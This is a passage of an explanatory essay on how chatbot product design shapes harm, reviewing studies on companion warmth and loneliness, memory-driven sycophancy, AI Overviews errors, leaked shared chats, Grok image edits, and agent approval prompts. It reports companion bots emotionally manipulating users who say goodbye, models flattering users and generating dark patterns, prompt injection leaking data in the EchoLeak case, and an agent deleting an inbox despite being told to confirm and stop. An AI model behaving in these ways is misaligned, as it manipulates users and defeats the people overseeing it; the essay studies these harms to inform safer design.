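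OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, an earlier summary of the work, linked voice to better wellbeing in brief use and worse outcomes with prolonged daily use. But the researchers could not establish that longer use caused the worse outcomes. People who were already struggling may have talked longer.

A null result rules out only effects large enough for the trial to detect. With $n$ people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

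$$d_{\min} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With about 327 people in each voice condition, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.22 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another.

The trial could also have missed a severe harm to a few people. If an engaging voice made 2% of users lonelier by a full standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, average loneliness would rise by 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what the trial could detect. Harm could realistically be concentrated like this, because OpenAI's automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions found that emotional engagement was rare, and that even among heavy voice users only a small group showed much of it.

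Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it compares designs. Whether using a chatbot at all makes people lonelier is a separate question.

### Warmth over four weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, changed the model's manner instead of its voice. They identified a direction $v$ in the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship, for example by simulating emotion or claiming lived experience. They then added it in different amounts:

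$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal representation of the conversation, $h'$ is the altered version, and $\lambda$ runs from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). Participants can't easily talk a model out of this alteration, as they sometimes can with a system prompt. By the researchers' measure, the median model released in 2025 behaved as if $\lambda$ were 0.28, so the typical assistant already leaned towards warmth.

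In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults had conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, and people never found the warm versions more helpful.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warm versions. It rose over the month with every version, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same period, people felt less understood by the AI. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" growing without "liking", a pattern psychologists also see in dependence. Most of these differences are only a few points, and sadness at the end of a month's routine is far from addiction. Still, four weeks of use had no discernible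 benefit for psychosocial health.

Moderately warm versions scored highest on both appeal and attachment, while very warm ones put people off. People who discussed emotional topics relied on the AI 8.6 points more than people who discussed politics, whereas warmth increased reliance by only 2.7 points. A product that steers people towards personal subjects may therefore affect reliance more than one that just sounds friendly.

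### Chatbots against diaries, word games and ordinary life

Other trials compared chatbots with other activities. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a two-week study of 296 first-semester students. Those who texted a randomly assigned fellow student became less lonely. Texting a supportive chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people in which a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness compared with word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

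The largest trial had a worse result. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that researchers at the economic research network CESifo asked half of 12,365 French adults to have personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, while the other half went about their lives as usual. The chatbot users found the conversations pleasant, but they reported more loneliness and lower life satisfaction than the other group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

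These results are compatible if the average harm is small. The figures below assume equal group sizes and leave out refinements such as adjusting for how lonely people were at the start.

| Trial | Comparison | People per group | Smallest detectable difference | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or two kinds of voice | 327 | 0.22 | None detected |
| 21-day companion trial | Chatbot or word games | 92 | 0.41 | None overall |
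| UBC | Chatbot or journal | 99 | 0.40 | No better than the journal |
| CESifo working paper | Chatbot or usual life | 6,180 | 0.05 | Increase |

Only the French trial was large enough to detect a small change. Its result could also come from the time the conversations took up, in which case a month of another compulsory activity might have done some of the same damage. 404 Media also reports a twelve-month survey of more than 2,000 people that linked higher chatbot use with higher loneliness, but such a link doesn't establish which came first.

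### Memory and agreement

Many chatbots summarise what a user has told them in a short profile and add it to later prompts. To measure how this affects sycophancy, Jain and colleagues gave a plain chatbot to 38 US college students, who sent an average of 90 queries each over two weeks. The researchers then had five models answer requests for personal advice, with and without material from those conversations. Another language model judged whether the advice included any criticism of the person asking.

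Attaching a memory profile increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout's agreement rose by 25% when it was given the full conversations, but a profile made no significant difference. GPT 5.1's agreement didn't change significantly with either.

Some of the increase in agreement did not depend on information about the user. When the researchers attached invented conversations, agreement still rose by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

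They also tested two of the models' explanations of political topics. The explanations moved roughly a quarter to half a point towards a student's views on a four-point scale, but only when the model had correctly inferred those views.

Jain and colleagues' study was a small one of students, and newer models may behave differently. It measured the advice but didn't test whether anyone would follow it. But users may have trouble noticing that memory has made a model's advice more flattering. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model access to earlier chats had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. If that holds elsewhere, a team that watches only satisfaction scores won't detect the change in its product's advice.

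Product engineers can decide which prompts include the user's profile. An app could include it when a user wants help with a cover letter and leave it out when they ask who was right in a quarrel with their sister. But leaving the profile out can withhold facts that good advice depends on, such as an illness, so each kind of request needs its own test.

### Replies that discourage leaving

Some people end a chat by saying goodbye, which gives the app a chance to respond before they go. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six companion apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, had none.

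GPT-4o wrote the user's side of every conversation, although the paper's abstract calls these farewells real. The apps' replies were genuine, but they came after only four exchanges, before any relationship could have developed. The audit can't identify the source of the behaviour, which might be the model's training or the company's system prompt. Character.ai also hosts millions of user-created characters, so the source there might be the person who wrote the character.

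De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 US adults chat with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant got one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you", with a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
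| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A hint that Jessie has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" more engagement applies only to the number of messages. Time spent rose about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half. Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, while enjoyment and guilt did not. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote again. About 43% of these people replied politely, and 75% repeated that they were leaving.

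Participants were paid and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the effect may be smaller on people who have a real reason to leave. It could be larger or smaller on someone who has talked to the same character for a year. Companies also have a commercial reason to be cautious, because in a further experiment the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to quit the app, especially when the reply was needy or coercive.

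Poor replies to farewells are probably one of the easier problems for a product team to fix. De Freitas and colleagues searched real chat logs for 60 common farewell phrases, and a manual check confirmed the method was accurate. Farewells appeared in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. An app could recognise goodbyes with a similar list and instruct the model to answer briefly and kindly. Before release, the team could send the model a few hundred farewells and read the replies.

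### The Character.AI notice

In February 2024, Character.AI displayed "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" in small text under its chats. Subramanian (2026), in *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety*, takes the wording from a lawsuit that Sewell Setzer's mother filed after he died by suicide at 14. He had spent months talking to a character on the site.

A notice of this kind can help if it tells people something they don't know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this with 1,500 people who chatted with a persuasive chatbot. One group saw a label saying that it was an AI, one group was told that it intended to persuade them, and a control group saw neither message. People learned almost nothing from the AI label, since 98% of the control group already knew they had talked to an AI, against 99% in the other two groups. About 30% of the control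 group remembered seeing a label when there had been none, which suggests that people now take such notices for granted.

Disclosing the intent to persuade did reduce persuasion, as the paper's title reports, and that notice told people something new. The equivalent on a companion app might be "This character's replies are meant to keep you talking", which few companies would volunteer. The experiment measured persuasion, and such a notice might do less to reduce attachment.

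The Character.AI notice is also limited because it addresses whether statements are true, and people can become attached to a character they know is fictional, as readers of novels do. It is too broad as well. If a character gave someone in distress the number of a real crisis line, the notice would cast doubt on that number too.

Subramanian, who works in product design, expects people to stop seeing repeated notices even when they remain visible on the screen, an effect designers call banner blindness. She compares such notices to a waiver she signed at an indoor play area. She barely read it, but it reminded her that she still had to watch her son just when she needed to. She wants disclosures to be similarly specific to the situation, and she thinks an hourly reminder is unlikely to solve emotional overreliance.

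She reasons from professional experience and gives no data on AI notices. The false memories in the label experiment are consistent with her account but don't prove it, because participants saw the label only once, before a single chat. Her argument also fits the problem with blanket warnings on answers. Companies' placement of these notices adds to the problem. When So and colleagues looked at Claude in January 2026, its notice that it is an AI and can make mistakes was in the smallest type on the screen.

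### Breaks, referrals and other safeguards

A break reminder is a message triggered by a timer. A Washington State law that takes effect in January 2027 also uses timers for AI notices, which must appear at least every three hours, or every hour for minors. But a timer that counts continuous use would miss people like the participants in the four-week warmth trial. They had 21 conversations of at most ten minutes each, no more than three and a half hours in a month, so a three-hour timer would never have gone off. A weekly total would better detect a habit of short conversations.

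The model's replies also have to be consistent with the reminder. If the app suggests a break and the character then begs the user to stay, the user may well stay. In the farewell experiment, people who got a plain goodbye left within 16 seconds on average, so removing the character's pleas might help users leave more than adding a reminder would.

A crisis referral gives a helpline number to a user who mentions suicide or self-harm. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small percentage of users of companion chatbots disclosed mental health crises, and the chatbots often replied inadequately or even harmfully. That is a good reason to put the referral in the application, where a separate detector can trigger a fixed message regardless of the chatbot's reply.

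Crises are hard to detect reliably because they are rare. Suppose 1,000 in every million conversations involve suicidal thoughts, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 900 conversations that involve suicidal thoughts and 9,990 that don't, so about 92% of its alerts will be false. That is tolerable for showing a helpline number on the screen but not for messaging somebody's parents, so the two actions need different thresholds even if they use the same detector.

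Washington's law also requires companies to publish how many referrals they issue, but Subramanian points out that it doesn't require failure rates. In this example, the company would report 10,890 referrals. Readers couldn't tell from that figure that the detector had missed 100 people, or whether anyone rang the number.

Routing uses similar signals to pass a conversation to a different model. The memory study gives some indirect support for routing, since a profile made most of the models more agreeable but not GPT 5.1. That doesn't mean GPT 5.1 gives better advice overall. A sudden switch may also hurt users. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported reactions like grief when Replika removed erotic roleplay. Someone in distress might stop talking altogether if a familiar character turned cold.

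Age checks are meant to apply stricter rules to minors. Xu and colleagues warn that these checks are imperfect and that users learn to get around them, but they still consider age worth knowing. A child's expectations of relationships can change without any sign in the conversation, so a detector that reads messages would miss the change. The voice, warmth and French trials are of limited help here because they all studied adults.

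Parental controls can alert a parent to signs of distress, but only if the company monitors private conversations. Subramanian calls this a surveillance problem and adds that a parent isn't always the safest person to tell. She considers having the AI ask the child's permission to contact a trusted adult without sharing the whole conversation, but doesn't claim to know what should happen if the child refuses. Teenagers who expect an alert may also stop confiding in the app. That could be good if they talk to a person instead, but bad if they talk to nobody or switch to a less careful product.

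### Benefits, and leaving adults to choose

Many people value these products for the features that worry researchers. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites Replika users who named emotional support as a key reason for using it. It also describes a study in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person, mainly because users felt heard. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. A person can feel better straight after a conversation and still be no better off, or somewhat worse off, a month later. The immediate relief may matter more than the later effect to someone who is awake and frightened at three in the morning.

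Xu and colleagues use such benefits to argue against restricting warmth for everyone. They cite cases in which a companion chatbot reduced suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. They also expect people who lose a warm chatbot to move to open-weight models or role-play communities, where nobody monitors them, instead of finding human support, but they give no figures for how many would.

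They also object to rules for fixed groups of vulnerable people. Such rules would cover a widow who is coping well but miss a healthy man of 40 in the month after his divorce. They propose responding instead to signs in the conversation, such as distress when the chatbot is unavailable, and letting each assessment expire when the situation ends. This avoids a permanent label, but the product would have to keep examining what people write, which brings back the privacy problem.

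For most adults, the evidence seems too weak to justify taking the choice away. The average effects are small or undetected, and adults are free to do many things that do them no good. A product can respect their choice by making memory easy to switch off and by offering a warm character as an option rather than the default. Respect for choice is also a strong reason not to manipulate people into staying when they say goodbye, because they have already chosen to leave.

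## How placement, sharing and rendering carry output further

The effects described so far fall mostly on the person who asked for the reply. Product decisions also determine how many people see a model's output ($N$ in the harm formula) and how much damage each bad output does ($s$). A search page can put a summary in front of people who never chose to use a chatbot. A share button can publish a private conversation, and an app that automatically acts on a model's text can leak a company's files.

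### Answers above the search results

Google's AI Overviews are short answers that a version of its Gemini model writes from web pages. They appear above the ordinary search results, and users can scroll past them but can't turn them off. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure of more than 2 billion users. Many of them may not realise that a model wrote what they are reading.

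Google's rule for when to show an Overview has a large effect on $N$. In March and April 2026 the researchers ran 55,393 trending searches from the US, and 13.7% of them brought up an Overview. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. At those rates, the same model would produce nearly seven times as many Overviews for a million questions as for a million other searches.

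The researchers split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and had another model, Grok 4.1, compare each claim with the pages the Overview cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. In most of these cases, the pages didn't mention the claim. In the rest, a page contradicted the claim or another page.

The rate was lower for health, where 5.2% of claims were unsupported. An average Overview contained about 13 claims, so if unsupported claims were spread at random, about half of health Overviews would include at least one. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster. The sample also included only 74 health Overviews.

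Google has criticised this kind of measurement before. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) quotes Google's objections to a different analysis, which used one AI model to grade another on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI. Google said the benchmark was full of errors and unlike real searches. The audit by Xu and colleagues is less open to those objections, because it used real searches and human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they rechecked. But half of its searches were about sport, and its checker couldn't read social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

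### The health answers

For an investigation published in January 2026, The Guardian showed Google's AI Overviews on medical topics to charities and medical experts. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* lists several of their objections. One Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. A director at Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said that following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another Overview listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, that they linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice, and that the vast majority of Overviews are factual.

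In another example, reported in Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*, an AI Overview on liver tests gave normal ranges without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so people could wrongly conclude that their results were healthy. Every number in such an answer may match its source, so an audit that compares claims with cited pages could miss the lack of context.

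Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* reports that Google then removed Overviews for two searches, which asked for the normal ranges for liver blood tests and liver function tests. Reworded versions of these searches still produced summaries at first, but no longer did some hours later. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) notes that Google removed Overviews for specific phrases, not for health searches as a whole. Blocking phrases reduces $N$ only for people who type those phrases, and there are dozens of ways to ask about a liver test.

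Google's placement of its warnings resembles the fold in the pharmacy app. Roya News' *Investigation Reveals New Risks for Google Users* reports a British newspaper's finding that the warning about possible errors in medical answers appears only after users click "Show more", and in smaller text. Google says the summaries themselves encourage people to consult specialists. Moving the warning up would take almost no work, but it would still be a blanket warning, which has drawbacks when the answers are good.

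### The same company's two search products

Google also offers AI Mode, a chat version of search that people have to click to enter. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* compares it with Overviews on test accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, using searches that testers wrote between May and July 2026. For each product, the testers identified 214 mental health prompts that called for a helpline or a medical referral. Overviews gave the appropriate resource for 58% of them and AI Mode for 77%.

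Part of the difference may come from the interface. AI Mode keeps earlier messages as context, while an Overview treats each search separately. After a series of searches about extreme weight loss, a tester asked about a red mark on their knuckles. The Overview suggested dermatitis and eczema, but AI Mode linked the mark to habitual purging and urged emergency care. The two products may also differ in their models and safety settings, and the test couldn't separate those differences from the effect of context. Google told Common Sense Media that it had made changes in response to some of the prompts, but the testers hadn't verified the changes by the time they published.

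Whatever the cause, the weaker product, Overviews, appears automatically. If Google sent recognisable crisis searches from Overviews to AI Mode or to its existing crisis box, more people would get the better response without new training. As with companion apps, some false alarms would be tolerable.

### What people do after reading an Overview

Google's defence of Overviews partly relies on users checking the sources. Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026) reports a field experiment on how Overviews change search behaviour. Xu and colleagues quote it as finding that Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%. PPC Land's *Explaining AI Overviews* gives 39.8% and 34.5% for a randomised experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users, probably the same study in a different draft. User satisfaction didn't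 measurably change.

A reader who stops at the Overview can't discover when its source contradicts it. Fewer clicks don't prove that people believe more false statements, though, because someone who wants the date of a football match has no reason to open a page.

Overviews should also be compared with what people would otherwise have read. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sources that Overviews cite average 0.73, while all the links on the first page of results average 0.62. The top link, which many people would have opened first, averages 0.78.

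Nobody outside Google can say how many people acted on a bad health answer. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) argues that such harm leaves no record outside the platform and that users have no way to report it. A complaint is more likely when the answer is about the person or organisation it harms. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes one such case, in which an Overview wrongly said that a publishing house ran subscription scams, and a Munich court granted the publisher an interim injunction on 28 May 2026.

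The court relied on an interface difference, distinguishing a list of search results from a summary, which it treated as Google's own content (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026). Google said that the decision wasn't final and repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). The click data make the option to verify a weak defence for most readers.

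### News alerts under a publisher's name

Apple's notification summaries posed a similar risk on the lock screen. A model on the phone condensed several alerts from the same app into a line or two. In December 2024, one summary of BBC News alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself, which the BBC had never reported. In early January 2025, before Luke Littler had played in the final of the world darts championship, another summary stated that he had won the title.

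The model wrote a false sentence, and the interface showed it with the BBC's name and icon and only a small symbol to mark it as a summary, so readers had good reason to trust it as much as they trust the BBC. The design also removed the usual protection against such errors, because no editor at the BBC or Apple saw the sentence before it appeared.

Apple first promised to make it clearer which alerts were summaries. In mid-January it suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3 and put the remaining summaries in italics. It later brought news summaries back in iOS 26 as an option, with a warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning.

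Italicising every summary is another blanket warning, so it would probably have helped less than the suspension. The number of people who saw each error is unknown. Each phone generated its own summary from the alerts that had accumulated on it, so the same BBC stories could produce a false summary on one phone and an accurate one on another.

### Private chats that became public

Sharing a chatbot conversation can cause harm even when the reply is entirely correct. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and the harm comes from somebody else reading those details.

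ChatGPT lets users create a link to a conversation. In 2025 the sharing window contained a tickbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with a note in smaller text underneath that the chat could appear in web searches. In July, Fast Company reported that a Google search turned up nearly 4,500 shared conversations, some with intimate details. On 31 July OpenAI removed the option, which it called a short-lived experiment that gave people too many chances to share things by accident. It also worked with search engines to take the pages down, but in August 404 Media reported that a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 shared conversations.

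The tickbox was empty by default, so users had to opt in. Some presumably wanted an audience. Others may have thought "discoverable" meant that a friend with the link could find the chat, or may have ticked the box without reading the small print. Nobody has published figures for either group. A link sent to a sister might reach only her, while a search listing could reach anyone, including an employer who searched for the right words.

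The Meta AI app, which launched in April 2025, had a public feed called Discover. Users had to tap "Share" and then "Post" to put a conversation there. By June, journalists were finding posts whose writers seemed to have thought they were private, including medical questions, legal troubles and home addresses. Some appeared under a recognisable name or profile. Meta said nothing appeared in the feed unless a user chose to post it, and introduced a warning that posts are public and shouldn't include sensitive information.

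In its defence, Meta described the button accurately but left out how people had learned to use such buttons. In many apps, "Share" opens a list of friends, and few people expect others to see their chats with an assistant. A final screen showing the post as strangers would see it, with the user's name and photo, would probably have prevented more mistakes than another sentence of warning. It would also have put off some people who meant to post.

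### Grok's edit button and public replies

In late December 2025, X added a button for editing images with xAI's chatbot Grok. It let people edit pictures other users had posted, without those users' permission. People could also reply to a photo and ask Grok's account to alter it, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. Many people used Grok to alter photos of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing.

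Grok's image model could produce such pictures and often did not refuse, which was a failure of the model and its filters. "Nudify" websites had offered the same capability for years, but X removed most of the effort, since a user no longer had to find a specialist site, save a photo, upload it and perhaps pay. The public reply then showed the image to the people most likely to know its subject, and showed every onlooker what to type. In the harm formula, the button raised $N$ and the reply raised both $N$ and $s$.

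Several groups measured the volume:

| Who counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, a researcher, for Bloomberg | 24 hours, 5–6 January 2026 | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour from Grok's account, against an average of 79 on five other leading sites |
| The New York Times | Nine days from 31 December | 4.4 million images of all kinds, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women |
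| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | 11 days from 29 December | About 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children |

The estimates use different periods and definitions. The Center classified a sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images, so its figure for children is based on about 100 pictures. It also didn't examine the prompts, and some of the 3 million images may have shown invented people or people who had asked for them. Bloomberg's comparison is the most useful for separating the model from the interface, because the other sites could also make such images. It probably misses pictures people made privately on those sites, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 85 to 1.

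Publicity from the platform's owner and the sight of other people's requests also seem to have mattered a great deal to the surge, which the button alone doesn't explain. By The New York Times's count, Grok posted only about 312,000 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared an edited picture of himself in a bikini. The number then rose about fourteenfold.

On 9 January, X restricted image requests in replies to paying subscribers, although people could still edit images for free in other parts of the product. On 14 January, it said it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Later that month, Reuters reporters found that the public account no longer produced such images in large numbers, but the separate Grok chatbot still did so for most of their test prompts, even when they said the subject hadn't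 consented. X had largely closed the public route, which protects people from being humiliated in front of their followers, but not from someone who makes the picture privately and sends it around.

Regulators responded quickly. The UK's Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January, asking among other things whether X had assessed the risks before it introduced Grok's features. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. California's attorney general demanded in a letter that xAI stop creating and distributing such material. None of these steps was a finding that X or xAI had broken the law.

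### When an app acts on what a model writes

A chat app can turn marks in a model's text into bold type, links and pictures, and some products also run code. In each case, the app acts on what the model wrote. Even displaying a picture can be risky, because the app has to request it from another computer, and the address in that request can carry information.

A model reads its instructions and its source material as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. An email or web page can contain sentences intended to steer the model, which security researchers call prompt injection. The model's output may then serve whoever wrote those sentences. Web developers have long treated anything a visitor types into a form as untrusted input, and they should treat a model's output the same way, even when the user and whoever wrote the system prompt are honest. OWASP, a software security non-profit,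 includes improper output handling in its 2025 list of the main risks for applications built on language models.

Researchers at Aim Security found an example in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. An outsider could send an email that influenced a later answer, and the way the application handled that answer could then send internal information out of the company without the employee clicking anything. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft rated it critical.

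Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers before the flaw's public disclosure in June 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It said the flaw hadn't affected any customers. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that an ordinary display feature made theft possible, though no theft is known.

Better training may make a model harder to steer, but it would be unwise to rely on training alone. The application can limit what happens when the model is fooled:

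| What the model writes | Risky handling | Safer handling |
|---|---|---|
| The address of an image | Load it automatically | Load images only from sources the product team has approved, with addresses the app builds itself |
| A link | Open it or fetch a preview | Show the real destination and wait for a click |
| Formatting or web code | Insert it straight into the page | Permit a short list of harmless formats and display the rest as plain text |
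| A program | Run it with the user's access | Run it in an isolated environment without private files or network access |

To show a packet of ibuprofen in the pharmacy app, the model could supply a product number. The app would look up that number in the chain's catalogue and fetch the picture. A manipulated model could still show the wrong packet, but it couldn't choose where to send the customer's medical details.

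The team should regularly check its list of approved sources, because a trusted service may pass requests on to others. It should also limit what the model reads. If Copilot's search excludes outside emails when an employee asks about internal finances, the text of those emails can't affect the answer. The drawback is that employees sometimes need an answer that combines outside emails with internal financial data. These measures lower $s$ without requiring the model to be right more often.

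### Interfaces that models write

Models increasingly write the buttons and forms as well as the text inside them. Chen, Shen and colleagues (*Deception at Scale*, 2025) asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 to produce parts of a shopping site, such as a search panel, a basket or a form for cancelling a membership. Four people with a background in interaction design examined the 1,080 results for dark patterns, which steer users into acting against their interests or intentions. They found at least one dark pattern in 55.8% of the results.

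The share of components with dark patterns varied widely by purpose. All 72 banners advertising deals contained a dark pattern, as did 95.8% of membership sign-ups and 81.9% of cancellation forms, but only 5.6% of search panels did. Some cancellation forms let users pause their membership but not cancel it.

The instructions also affected how often components contained a dark pattern. With no stated priority, 52.5% did. The share rose to 68.3% when the system prompt set ordinary commercial goals, such as maximising sales and time on the site. It was 46.7% with a prompt based on usability principles, but the difference from the baseline wasn't statistically significant.

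In a second, smaller study, the researchers tried three other prompts on six types of component and two of the models. A plain instruction to avoid deceptive design gave 48.6%, a definition of deception gave 45.8%, and a list of human values such as privacy and autonomy gave 38.9%, compared with a baseline of 54.2%. With only 72 components per prompt, the differences weren't statistically significant. The results suggest that a product team could include such a prompt but shouldn't let it replace a review.

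The headline rate depends on a broad definition. About a fifth of the dark patterns used colour to encourage action, such as a red button meant to create urgency, and many designers would consider some of these ordinary emphasis. Others were counted because a privacy notice was missing, though a real site might display one elsewhere on the page. The annotators also counted problems that appeared only in the model's written explanation of its design. No customers used the components, so the study measured how often models produce such designs, not how much money or privacy anyone lost.

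The study by Chen and colleagues also can't establish that models are worse than people, because they compared their results with an earlier survey of 11,000 shopping sites only by type of dark pattern. On the human-made sites, 91% of the instances used social pressure, such as low-stock warnings. Among the models' instances, 63.2% manipulated the visual presentation and 14.0% used social pressure. A reviewer who looks for the patterns common on human-made sites may therefore miss the ones that models produce most often.

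In an earlier study by Krauß and colleagues, 20 people used ChatGPT to build shopping pages. Every page contained at least one dark pattern, and *SusBench* (2025) adds that the model gave developers no warning. The participants had wanted more purchases or newsletter sign-ups but hadn't asked for manipulation. A product engineer can easily pass this unintended behaviour on to customers by accepting code that looks finished.

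The effect on $N$ depends on when the model generates the interface. If a shop with 10,000 customers generates one sign-up form for everyone, either all of them see a dark pattern or none do, and a designer can check the form before release. If the shop generates a new form for each customer, about 5,600 of them would see a dark pattern at the study's overall rate, and nobody could check every form in advance. For products that generate a new interface for each user, it seems safer to let the model choose among components that a person has already reviewed, at least for payments, consent and cancellation.

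### What other defaults would have cost

Most people keep a product's defaults, so the default a company chooses often determines how widely an output spreads. The last column below is an outsider's judgement, because the companies haven't published the costs.

| Product | Default | Alternative | Likely cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | On, with no off switch and the medical warning behind "Show more" | An off switch and a visible warning | Little engineering, but fewer people reading Overviews |
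| Apple's news summaries | On for news apps once a user enabled summaries, with a faint label | Off for news until the user chooses them | Longer lists of alerts |
| ChatGPT sharing | Private, with a tickbox for search engines | No search option | Fewer useful chats for strangers to find |
| Meta AI | Private until the user tapped "Share" and "Post" | A preview of the public post | An emptier feed |
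| Grok on X | Editing open to others, replies public | Editing only with the poster's permission, results visible only to the person who asked | Less activity and publicity for Grok |
| Copilot | Some outside content could load automatically | Strict limits on what the app loads | Some missing pictures and continual upkeep |
| Model-written shop pages | No warning to the developer | A check before release | A designer's time |

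The engineering in the first five rows looks modest, and OpenAI, Apple and X all changed their products within weeks of public complaints. The larger cost was probably commercial, because a search company wants people to read its answers and a company with a new feed wants people to post. ChatGPT's tickbox and Meta's two taps also show that a private default isn't enough if people misunderstand the control that overrides it.

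Reversing a default after release is much harder than choosing a different one beforehand. OpenAI could delete a tickbox but not the copies of conversations that others had already downloaded. X could block new edits, but people had saved the old ones. The BBC couldn't send a correction to everyone who had seen the false alert about Mangione, because it didn't know which phones had displayed it.

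## How approval screens govern what agents do

An AI agent can delete a file or spend money without anyone reading its output first. Most agents therefore pause before some actions and show an approval prompt, a screen where a person allows or refuses the next step. In the harm formula, each justified refusal lowers $r$ because it stops a bad output from becoming an action.

### From proposal to action

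Suppose the pharmacy chain lets its assistant place orders, and a customer types "renew my blood pressure tablets". The model proposes an action in structured text, `place_order(item=48213, quantity=3, address=2)`. The app turns this into the question "Order your blood pressure tablets?" and shows it above two buttons. The customer taps "Allow", and the app sends the order to the warehouse.

Suppose a user approves a sentence describing a delivery of tablets, and the app then runs code that sends them to address 2, the flat she left last year. The template that turned the code into a sentence left out the address. Showing her the code wouldn't have helped, because "address=2" means nothing to her. Developers have similar trouble with commands. `find . -mtime +90 -delete` looks like a search, but it deletes every file in the current folder and its subfolders that hasn't changed for about three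 months.

The application itself also has to enforce the pause for approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to interpret. A product engineer can write code that blocks every deletion until the person clicks to approve it, whatever the model writes. That code should run exactly the action the person saw, and ask for approval again if any detail changes.

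### How developers treat the prompts

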